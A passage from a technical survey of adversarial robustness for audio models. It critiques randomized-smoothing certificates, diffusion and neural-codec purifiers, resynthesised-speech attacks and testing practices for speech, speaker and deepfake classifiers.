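The guarantee comes from comparing the distribution of noisy inputs around x with the one around x + δ, so it covers only changes to the values that received the noise. Every later processing step counts as part of f. If a defender adds noise to the waveform, the guarantee covers changes to the waveform, however non-smooth or hard to differentiate the front end is, whereas noise added to the log-mel spectrogram gives a guarantee only about changes to the spectrogram.

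Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify a small batch of noisy copies to guess the top label, then a much larger batch of n copies to find a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the bound is not above ½, the procedure abstains.

### A radius set by the number of samples

The estimate limits the certifiable radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the true p may be slightly below 1. The lowest value consistent with that result solves pⁿ = α, so the bound on p cannot exceed α^(1/n).

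Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies and α = 0.001 to certify classifiers of spoken commands and environmental sounds. Their bound on p therefore cannot exceed 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.99931, and no radius can exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99931) ≈ 3.1986σ

The table shows results for noise added to the waveform. A clip counts as certified if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly with a radius above zero.

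| σ | Median radius, both datasets | Certified accuracy, Speech Commands | Certified accuracy, ESC-50 | Median SNR, Speech Commands | Median SNR, ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 68.70% | 83.98 dB | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 68.53% | 77.96 dB | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 68.17% | 71.94 dB | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.53% | 65.92 dB | 72.91 dB |

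Every median radius in the table equals 3.1986σ. For at least half the clips behind each median, all 10,000 copies got the same label, so their radius depends only on σ, n and α. Park and colleagues remark that the two datasets share a median radius of 0.007996 at the lowest noise level. Any two networks whose labels usually don't change under such faint noise would share it too. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the same networks could have reached a radius of about 3.81σ.

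The certified accuracies are also hard to distinguish from ordinary accuracy, because a clip with a tiny certified radius counts as much as one with the largest possible radius. Cohen and colleagues instead report the share of images certified at a stated radius. On Speech Commands, increasing σ eightfold barely changed the result, which suggests that the noise was too quiet to test the limits of the network's robustness.

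### How loud a certified perturbation can be

To make the radii easier to interpret, Park and colleagues convert them to signal-to-noise ratios with the formula 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / R). The ratio for ESC-50 is 6.99 decibels higher than for Speech Commands at every noise level, and they attribute this to the different energies of the waveforms. The difference comes entirely from the length of the clips. The figures fit a root-mean-square level of 1 for every clip, which gives a clip of N samples an ℓ2 norm of √N. That is 126.5 for one second at 16 kHz and 282.8 for five seconds, and

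20 · log₁₀(282.8 / 126.5) = 10 · log₁₀ 5 = 6.99

The figure is higher because the same radius, spread over a clip five times as long, allows a quieter perturbation. It is not evidence about environmental sounds or the network that classifies them.

The perturbations these certificates cover are all extremely quiet. Storing speech with a level of 0.05 as 16-bit samples introduces rounding errors about 75 decibels below the speech. At σ = 0.0025, the typical certificate for a spoken command covers only perturbations at least 84 decibels below the command, so it doesn't cover those rounding errors. The largest typical certificate covers perturbations up to a level 66 decibels below the speech, which is still about 10 decibels quieter than the perturbations that Subramanian and colleagues needed, on average, to fool an undefended log-mel network on other sounds. These certificates are valid,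 but they don't show that smoothing made the classifiers harder to fool.

Audio itself is probably not the cause. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, using noise with σ = 0.25. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, that radius corresponds to a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 52 decibels. Their noise was half as strong as such a photograph, whereas the loudest noise Park and colleagues used was only 2% as strong as the sound.

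Some audio classifiers tolerate much more noise. The speaker classifier that Joshi and colleagues tested as an uncertified defence kept 98.0% clean accuracy with noise at σ = 0.2, which was louder than the speech. If 10,000 noisy copies of a five-second recording with a level of 0.05 all got the same label, the certified radius would be 0.64, or about 27 decibels below the recording. That guarantee would be useful, but it would not cover the ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 at which the classifier scored 97.7%. Changing all 80,000 samples by 0.01 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.83, or 14σ, and no feasible number of copies could certify a radius that large.

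The same conversion limits every audio certificate of this kind. For a recording of N samples, an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√N, which shrinks as the recording gets longer.

### Noise added to the spectrogram

Park and colleagues also added the noise to the log-mel spectrogram. On ESC-50 with σ = 0.02, this certified 68.42% of clips, compared with 65.53% for noise on the waveform. On Speech Commands, waveform noise certified more clips, 92.10% compared with 91.59% for the spectrogram. They warn that the ESC-50 result doesn't show spectrogram smoothing is better, because the two certificates cover different things.

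There are also two simpler reasons to discount the difference of 2.9 points. It is smaller than the reported spread of the waveform result (±2.95 points over five folds and three random seeds), and the two kinds of noise are not equally strong. If the features are natural logarithms with no further scaling, noise of 0.02 typically changes the energy in a band by 2%, or less than 0.1 decibels. Noise of 0.02 on the waveform fills every pause and can mask the quiet bands. With fainter noise (σ = 0.0025), the waveform version certified 68.70%, slightly more than the spectrogram version.

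The spectrogram certificate also covers very little. Its radius is at most 0.064 for a whole five-second clip, which has about 32,000 log-mel values. That allows a change of about 0.0004 in every value, or of 0.28 decibels if only one value changes. Adding a faint sound to a silent stretch would far exceed the limit, because doubling the energy in just one quiet band raises its logarithm by more than ten times the radius.

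Converting a certificate for the front end's output into one for waveforms would require a bound on how much the front end can magnify a change to the waveform. That bound is very loose because the logarithm is so steep at low energies. Adding the noise to the waveform avoids the problem because the certified classifier then includes the front end.

### Gain, clipping and normalisation

How loud a perturbation of a given radius is relative to the recording also depends on the recording's volume. Doubling every sample doubles the norm of the signal, so a perturbation of norm R becomes 6 decibels quieter relative to it. Park and colleagues scale each clip once, before adding noise. They multiply a recording with an original level of 0.05 by 20, so a radius of 0.064 after scaling corresponds to 0.0032 in the original samples. An attacker alters the recording before the system computes this gain,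 but that hardly weakens the guarantee, because scaling two nearly identical recordings to the same level does not move them noticeably further apart than applying the same gain to both.

Changes made after adding the noise affect which classifier is certified. If the system clips every noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, the theorem still holds for the same set of waveform perturbations, but it applies to a classifier that clips its input first. The certificate therefore covers a deployed system only if that system also clips. Park and colleagues explain this in their theoretical section, but later write that clipping changes the set of perturbations being certified.

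In their experiment at σ = 0.0025, certified accuracy on Speech Commands was 92.25% without clipping and 80.05% with it. On ESC-50, clipping lowered certified accuracy by 15 points to 53.70%. They found that the total change to the audio clip, including the noise, had a norm 272 times that of the noise alone on Speech Commands and 231 times on ESC-50.

Clipping would cause nearly all of this change even without noise. A signal with a root-mean-square level of 1 must have samples beyond ±1 unless every sample is exactly 1 or −1. A pure tone at this level peaks at 1.41 and spends half its time outside the range. Speech is far more uneven, with short loud peaks between pauses. The noise has a level of 0.0025, so a ratio of 272 means that clipping changed the spoken commands by about 272 × 0.0025 = 0.68, or 68% of their level.

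The fall in accuracy therefore probably measures how badly these networks handle heavily distorted sound, which was absent from their training data. Classifying clipped recordings without noise would test this. The ratio also depends on σ. With noise eight times as loud, the same distortion would give a ratio of about 34.

The result for peak normalisation is more puzzling. Park and colleagues define it as

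T(x̃) = x̃ · ‖x‖∞ / ‖x̃‖∞

where x is the clean clip and x̃ the noisy one, so the noisy clip gets the same peak as the clean one. Noise of 0.0025 can hardly move the peak by more than 0.01. If the peak is around 8, the gain differs from 1 by about 0.1% at most, and the total change should be nearly the same size as the noise. The ratio ought to be close to 1, but they report 351.

A ratio of 351 means that the change was 88% as large as the clip. This would happen if the code scaled each clip to a peak of 1 instead of to its original peak. Dividing a clip with a peak of 8.2 by 8.2 removes 88% of its amplitude, and a peak about eight times the root-mean-square level is plausible for speech. If this explanation is right, the large ratio comes from a drop in volume of about 18 decibels, and a listener would still hear the same word.

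A defender can also certify robustness to volume changes directly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) mainly deals with images but includes a small test on Speech Commands. Successive volume changes add when measured in decibels, so the method can add random noise to the volume setting and apply the theorem to that single number, with an allowance for rounding samples to 16 bits. It certified 92% accuracy for changes of up to 1 decibel, 89% for 2, 83% for 3 and 69% for 4.

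Raising the volume by 4 decibels changes a waveform by 58% of its norm, which is hundreds of times the radius of any of the waveform certificates. But the guarantee covers only changes in volume, so it excludes even faint noise that alters the samples in any other way.

### Certifying a speaker's identity

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted smoothing to systems that represent each voice as a vector of length 1. Such a system stores an average vector, called a centroid, for each enrolled speaker, and assigns a new recording to the nearest centroid. Korzh and colleagues add noise to the waveform many times and average the resulting vectors to get g(x). If c₁ and c₂ are the nearest and second-nearest centroids, the certified radius is

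R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ), with φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂)

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The quantity φ takes the place of p in the ordinary theorem, but it usually stays well below 1. Suppose that g(x) matches c₁ perfectly and c₂ is at right angles to it. Then φ is ½ + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854, and the radius is only 1.05σ. If the two speakers sound more alike, with a cosine similarity of ½ between their centroids, φ falls to 0.75 and the radius to 0.67σ.

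Korzh and colleagues tested the method on VoxCeleb, which contains recordings of well-known people. By default, they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each, tested three-second clips from 118 of them, and used noise with σ = 0.01. ECAPA-TDNN, which reads mel spectrograms, identified 95.0% of clean recordings correctly, and a network from the Pyannote toolkit, which reads the waveform, identified 88.3%. They added the noise to the waveform for both networks, so the certificates cover the same kind of change even though the front ends differ.

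At the default noise level, the plotted radii reach only about 0.005. Spreading a perturbation of length 0.004 evenly over three seconds of sound changes each sample by 0.000018, which is less than one step of 16-bit audio. The 2024 version of *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* shows larger radii for ordinary smoothing, up to about 0.04, which is close to the ceiling of 3.81σ for 100,000 noisy copies.

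The ordinary smoothing theorem works for any procedure that returns a label, including one that names the speaker with the nearest centroid. It therefore also applies to systems that produce vectors, though Korzh and colleagues prefer their own method for these systems because it does not need the probability of each speaker. A defender who used the ordinary theorem could count how often each speaker is named, and would probably get a larger radius.

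The stated confidence is also a problem. To find the two nearest centroids, the method needs a correct confidence interval for the distance to every enrolled speaker. Korzh and colleagues give the probability of an error somewhere as at most

1 − (1 − α)^(K + 1)

for K speakers. With their default values, α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, this comes to 67%. The true error rate is probably far lower, because intervals of this kind are very cautious, but a guarantee that may fail 67% of the time is not much of a guarantee. The remedy is cheap. A much smaller α would widen the intervals only slightly, and Korzh and colleagues found that changing α between 0.01 and 0.0001 had little effect on their results.

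They also ran PGD attacks with perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of 1.0 and found that accuracy held up far beyond the certified radii, with or without smoothing. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might narrow this gap. Part of the gap may also arise because the certificate has to hold for the worst classifier consistent with the measurements.

Longer recordings gave larger radii, up to a point. Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution photograph can tolerate more noise per pixel because many pixels carry the same information. A longer recording likewise gives more evidence of who is speaking, though not of any single word.

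Each certificate applies to one recording. A second recording of the same person has to be certified separately, and may get a much smaller radius or no certificate.

### Certifying a transcript

Speech recognition creates another difficulty because noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 copies with noise 15 decibels below the speech typically gave 100 different transcripts, which makes a vote among whole sentences useless. They instead used ROVER, a tool that aligns the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position.

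With noise of σ = 0.02, ROVER lowered the word error rate of DeepSpeech 2 on LibriSpeech from 63% to 50%. Training the recogniser on noisy speech lowered the rate to 16%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 12%. Without noise, the original recogniser had an error rate of 9.7%.

Olivier and Raj then attacked the system with full knowledge of the defence, averaging the gradient over 16 draws of noise. The table gives word error rates for 100 recordings under 50-step PGD, capped at 100%. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to produce a chosen sentence or something close to it.

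| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Training on noise only (σ = 0.01) | 12% | 50% | 82% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Training, noise and ROVER (σ = 0.01) | 9% | 31% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Training, noise and ROVER (σ = 0.02) | 14% | 34% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |

The defence helped even against attacks that took its randomness into account. Targeted attacks needed perturbations four to nine times as large in amplitude. But the voting made little difference under attack. At σ = 0.01 and 25 decibels, a single noisy transcript had an error rate of 57%, slightly lower than the 59% with ROVER.

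None of these figures is certified, but Olivier and Raj show how a certificate would work. Given a sentence s and a limit k on the word error rate, such as 10%, a noisy copy passes if its transcript differs from s by less than k, and fails otherwise. This turns transcription into classification with two labels, so the theorem applies. If noisy copies pass with probability at least p, they will still pass more than half the time after any perturbation with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

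The sentence s can be the recogniser's own transcript, so the guarantee covers the output's stability but not its correctness. It applies to single noisy transcripts, but not to the sentence ROVER assembles from several of them.

Olivier and Raj computed no certificates, because each sentence would have needed tens of thousands of runs of a large recogniser. Even a perfect result would have covered only quiet perturbations. With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 noisy copies that all passed, the certified radius for a ten-second recording at a level of 0.05 would be 0.064, or about 50 decibels below the speech. The quietest PGD attack they report was 15 decibels louder than this limit.

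## Diffusion models and neural codecs as audio purifiers

Among the purifiers tried on speaker identification, Defense-GAN blurred the speech it rebuilt, and the vocoder lost nearly all its protection once the attacker had an exact gradient. Diffusion models and neural codecs rebuild speech more faithfully, which deals with the blurring. It is harder to establish whether they also withstand a well-made attack.

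### From DiffPure to AudioPure

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise. During training, its designers mix a clean input x with Gaussian noise z in many small steps. After t steps the mixture is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z

where aₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ. By subtracting a little of it at a time, it can work back from xₜ to something like x.

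A purifier runs only the first few of these steps. It adds enough noise to mask an adversarial perturbation, removes the noise with the network, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This doesn't require retraining the classifier or collecting adversarial examples. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also erases the content. Nie and colleagues applied the idea to images in 2022 with DiffPure, which had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

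Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, adapted the method to audio as AudioPure and tested it on the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. The main version purifies the waveform with DiffWave, a ready-made audio diffusion model, before the front end computes a mel spectrogram. It uses three of the model's 200 steps, which add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 if DiffWave follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues give for their spectrogram model. A second version purifies the mel spectrogram itself with an image diffusion model, which they trained from scratch on spectrograms.

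Every attack in the main test altered the waveform. PGD could change each sample by up to 0.002 (the ℓ∞ limit), about a twelfth of the added noise, or change the whole recording by an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.253. Since 0.002 · √16,000 = 0.253, the ℓ2 attacker can make every change the ℓ∞ attacker can, and others. The attacker also knew the defence. To save memory, Wu and colleagues computed the defence's gradient by the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process instead of storing every step.

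| Defence | No attack | ℓ∞, 10 steps | ℓ∞, 100 steps | ℓ2, 10 steps | ℓ2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 6% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Downsampling | 99% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Band-pass filter | 99% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 73% | 65% |
| AudioPure, waveform | 97% | 89% | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| AudioPure, spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 71% | 74% | 49% |

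The filters did not help, as in earlier adaptive tests. Adversarial training worked well and did not reduce accuracy on clean audio, perhaps because Speech Commands has far more training recordings than the 40-speaker task.

AudioPure's waveform and spectrogram versions rank differently depending on the attack. Under ten steps of ℓ∞ PGD, the spectrogram version leads by three points. Under 100 steps it trails by 13 points, and by 35 with the ℓ2 budget. Wu and colleagues suggest it trails because a spectrogram holds less information than the waveform. Taking the logarithm of the spectrogram may also matter, since this can magnify a faint perturbation beyond what a fixed amount of spectrogram noise will cover. But the two diffusion models also differed in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the representation.

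The right amount of noise depends on the size of the perturbation. With one diffusion step, the waveform version kept 94% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a perturbation size of 0.002, but 0% at 0.016. With five diffusion steps, it kept 84% and 69% respectively. Other defences did worse on the same digits. A speech denoiser trained jointly against attacks kept 41% accuracy under 70-step PGD, and a penalty on gradients kept at most 18%. Defense-GAN with an audio generator recognised only 8% of the digits even without an attack.

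Wu and colleagues also certified a version that adds much louder noise (σ = 0.5) and denoises in a single step. It certified 40% of clips at a radius of 0.25, which is nearly equal to the attacks' ℓ2 budget. For speech at a level of 0.05, that radius covers perturbations as loud as 28 decibels below the speech, far louder than those covered by the certificates of Park and colleagues. The diffusion model added little at this radius, since a classifier trained on noisy speech certified 39% without one. At a radius of 1.5, the system with the diffusion model certified 13% and the classifier alone certified 3%.

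### Better gradients for the image version

The adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on a numerical solver, whose errors can give an attack inaccurate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of gradient. Under PGD with adjoint gradients, averaged over the defence's randomness, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38%. For the second kind, Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fitted in memory, and accuracy fell to 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

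Other re-tests of DiffPure give different figures, all well below the original 70.64%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 55.96% with exact gradients through the whole system. *ADBM* (2024) reports between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise the defence adds. Many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models score higher than DiffPure does in these re-tests.

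Weak tests persist partly because strong ones take so much computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier handled only 16 images a day on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 pictures moved them further from the clean originals, raising the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that movement comes from the purifier's random noise, so two runs on the same picture give quite different results.

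This randomness makes the defence hard to attack. Ordinary PGD left 71.9% accuracy, and averaging the gradient over many noise draws lowered it to 59.3%. When Liu and Wei used the same noise draws for the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. That figure measures the protection that remains without the randomness, not the accuracy a user would see, because a real attacker cannot know the draws in advance. Some protection remains because, with fixed noise, the purifier shrinks the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size.

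### Noise with and without the denoiser

Wu and colleagues reported that averaging over noise draws barely affected AudioPure, but they used adjoint gradients. The errors in these gradients may be smaller than on images, since AudioPure runs only three denoising steps, compared with about a hundred for DiffPure. Even so, a drop half as large as the one Lee and Kim found would eliminate AudioPure's lead over adversarial training.

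Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested AudioPure on a different task, speaker verification. Their attack was 50-step BIM with momentum, and its perturbations averaged more than 30 decibels below the speech. The table gives equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN, so lower is better. AudioPure used a single diffusion step, which adds about as much noise as the plain-noise defence.

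| Defence | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | Attack follows the defence's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain noise of 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, no denoiser | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Denoising added no robustness against an attack that was not adapted to the defence. Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the added noise, and proposed replacing the slow denoiser with a network that predicts useful noise for each recording. Their re-test of an older purifier supports this conclusion. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) runs the denoiser directly on the attacked speech without adding noise, and its error rate was still 28.15% under the attack that was not adapted to it.

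The adaptive test is evidence against the conclusion. When the attacker used gradients computed through the defence, the error rate with plain noise was four times that with AudioPure. The denoiser may remove part of the perturbation that noise alone cannot mask. Or it may make the gradient less reliable, because denoising adds fresh noise. Bai and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over noise draws, so their result fits either explanation.

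Stopping an attack is also easier than recovering the correct output. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) tested a diffusion purifier in front of a voice-cloning system. The purifier cut the success rates of two attacks from over 99% to below 3%, but the purified voice sometimes resembled a third person's instead of the original speaker's.

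### How a codec discards detail

A neural codec compresses sound with a pair of trained networks. The encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, and the codec replaces the vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. A second codebook approximates what the first one missed, a third approximates what is still missing, and so on:

qₖ = the entry in codebook k closest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

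Here r₁ is the encoder's vector. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. With few codebooks, the codec keeps only the coarse shape of the speech and may remove a small perturbation. Adding codebooks preserves more of both. Choosing the closest entry shatters the gradient, as rounding does.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) by passing audio through them before it reached one of two speech recognisers, Whisper or wav2vec 2.0. The tests used up to 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, scaled to a peak amplitude of 1, and 100-step attacks. The neural codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second, less than 2% of the rate of uncompressed 16 kHz speech.

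The table shows word error rates for Whisper, which scored 5.3% on clean speech without a codec. In the first column of results, the attacker ignored the codec. In the other two columns, the attacker used BPDA with the identity function and averaged the gradient over eight noisy copies. The undefended recogniser faced ordinary PGD in all three columns.

| Codec | Codec ignored, budget 0.001 | BPDA, budget 0.005 | BPDA, budget 0.02 |
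|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% | 95.5% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% |

Neural codecs appear to be far better defences than MP3 or Opus, a conventional codec for internet calls, but the BPDA figures for them cannot be close to the true worst case. The BPDA attack, which took the codecs into account and had five times the budget, did less damage than the attack that did not take them into account. An informed attacker could always use the second attack instead.

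Prescott and colleagues therefore built a smoother stand-in for the codebooks. While the attack runs, the stand-in replaces the single closest entry with an average of all the entries, in both the forward and the backward pass. Each entry has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖rₖ − e‖² / τ)

for an entry e. As the attack proceeds, τ shrinks and the average approaches the entry that the codec would really choose. The test itself always uses the real codec. At a budget of 0.005, this attack raised error rates well above those under BPDA, most of all when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks.

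It also overturned the recommendation to use a moderate number of codebooks, which had often worked best against attacks that ignored the codec. Under the new attack that advantage largely disappeared, and error rates mostly levelled off or fell as the codec used more codebooks. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack to each codec, so an attacker who did could probably do more damage.

### Speech resynthesised from altered features

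All these defences assume that the attacker adds a small change to the waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compared that kind of attack with speech resynthesised from altered features. The researchers prepared every attack on an undefended copy of Whisper, then ran the recordings through several defences. These are word error rates on LibriSpeech:

| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Resynthesised speech |
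|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure stopped PGD almost completely but did very little against resynthesised speech. Three other forms of adversarial training had error rates of 67% to 71%. The difference between waveform attacks and resynthesised speech is smaller for VMI-FGSM, a waveform attack whose examples transfer well between models. WaveGuard did about equally badly against VMI-FGSM and resynthesised speech, so it did not control the waveform attack either. Tests on Mandarin gave similar results, though one entry looks wrong because it gives AudioPure a character error rate of 27.7% on clean speech but only 6.0% under one of the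 attacks.

Resynthesised speech lies outside the budgets these defences were built for, so their failure against it does not contradict their claims. The vocoder's new phase alone can change nearly every sample without changing how the speech sounds. Ten volunteers could not tell the attacked recording from the original in 86% of pairs, and their own transcripts had an error rate of only 5.5%. AudioPure may fail here because the recording already resembles natural speech, which leaves the denoiser little to remove. However, the comparison has no common budget, because the researchers chose each attack's settings by automatic ratings of speech quality.

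### Purification for deepfake detectors

Purification poses an extra risk for synthetic speech detectors because making a recording more natural may erase the traces that reveal a fake. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, propose strongly purifying only suspicious recordings. Their system first purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. If the score changes a lot, the system purifies the recording again, much more strongly. Otherwise, the detector scores the original.

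Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned an image diffusion model on spectrograms of real and fake speech to use as the purifier. It cleans the magnitudes but keeps the recording's phase, so any part of the perturbation in the phase passes through. They tested three detectors that take the waveform as input. The table gives equal error rates for two of them at a perturbation budget of 0.005. The adaptive attack used BPDA with the identity function and ran for 20 steps. For the randomised defences, it also averaged over noise draws.

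| Defence | AASIST, fixed attack | AASIST, adaptive attack | RawGAT-ST, fixed attack | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Diffusion on every recording | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Diffusion on suspicious recordings | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

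Selective purification worked much better than purifying every recording when the attacker did not know about it. It also hardly affected clean recordings. Its advantage shrank under the adaptive attack, which was optimised to keep the score shift just below the threshold. For AASIST, the system flagged 93% of attacked recordings under fixed attacks but only 33% under the adaptive one. For RawGAT-ST, the lead of 0.8 points in the adaptive test represents one recording out of 120 fakes.

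Even these adaptive figures probably overstate how robust the diffusion defences are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the identity function is a fair stand-in for filters and compression, because they leave an image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much for that. Quantisation still beat both diffusion defences on AASIST, but its score is not reliable either, since Hussain and colleagues defeated quantisation with the same kind of gradient and 5,000 steps instead of 20.

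Kayhan and Yan also tried WavePurifier, a diffusion purifier designed for audio that treats frequency bands separately. With the same fine-tuned model, it did about as well as purifying the whole spectrogram at one strength, slightly worse on two detectors and slightly better on the third. The selective system is also slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds for an average clean recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

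### Audio design or stronger tests

Stronger testing explains more of these differences than audio-specific design does. When Lee and Kim changed only the gradient used to attack DiffPure, its accuracy changed by 28 points, about twice AudioPure's lead over adversarial training under the longest ℓ∞ attack. With codecs, a better gradient changed which settings looked best. A diffusion purifier's high score on audio is therefore weak evidence that purification works better on audio than on images, where similar scores fell once testers used better gradients.

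The best evidence for audio-specific design is still the comparison between AudioPure's two versions, because the attacker had the same waveform budgets in both. The 35-point gap under the ℓ2 attack is large, but part of the waveform version's lead might come from giving the attacker a less useful gradient, and the attacks on it relied on the method that had misled testers on images. With only three denoising steps, an exact gradient should fit in memory. Repeating the attacks on both versions with that gradient, first averaged over many noise draws and then with the noise fixed, would show how much of the gap comes from working on the waveform.

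Better gradients would give a more accurate score for small waveform changes, but they would not reveal an attack that uses resynthesised speech, because the waveform budget excludes it.

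## How to test a defence in a new modality

Many audio results are hard to interpret because of how researchers tested the defence. Some used attacks that were not adapted to the defence, some took their perturbation budgets from image benchmarks, and some did not carry gradients all the way back to the waveform. The standard advice on avoiding such mistakes comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Every item on their checklist would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence can pass every item, while some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, do not meet them all.

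They also recommend trying an image defence on at least one other kind of input, and suggest audio because, like images, it consists of many nearly continuous numbers. Most of the checklist applies to audio unchanged. The main additions concern where the attacker makes the change and how loud that change may be.

### The threat and the budget

Testers should first state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a defence's claims without this statement. For audio, testers should also specify whether the attacker plays a sound in the room, alters the recording or edits the spectrogram. Lu's comparison of photographs and sounds left this out.

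The attacker should know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot recover it by querying the system. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a vocoder's weights fail the first because replacing them means training a new network.

An ℓ∞ budget for sound should depend on the level of each recording. If a recording has a root-mean-square level r, the budget for a chosen signal-to-noise ratio is

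ε = r · 10^(−SNR/20)

In *TransferBreaker*, a study of speech recognisers, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) set the ratio at 27 decibels. That allows changes of 0.0022 for speech at a level of 0.05, and 0.0009 for quieter speech at 0.02. With the formula, Bulat and colleagues would have seen that their largest budget allowed changes louder than typical speech.

A signal-to-noise ratio allows comparisons between studies, but it does not measure whether a listener would notice the perturbation. In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, attacked speech at 27 decibels scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, an automatic measure of intelligibility. It scored only 3.0 on PESQ, a measure of sound quality that runs up to about 4.5, because a faint hiss remained in the pauses. The ℓ2 norm has the same weakness. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, points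 out that a jarring sound can have a small norm.

A better audibility limit uses masking, the tendency of loud sounds to hide quieter ones. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked networks that remove background noise from speech. For each cell of the spectrogram, they calculated a threshold θ, in decibels, below which a listener should not hear an added sound. The threshold takes account of sounds at nearby frequencies and of those shortly before and after. Wherever the level P of the perturbation exceeded θ, they scaled that cell of its Fourier transform D down:

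D ← D · min(1, 10^((θ − P)/20))

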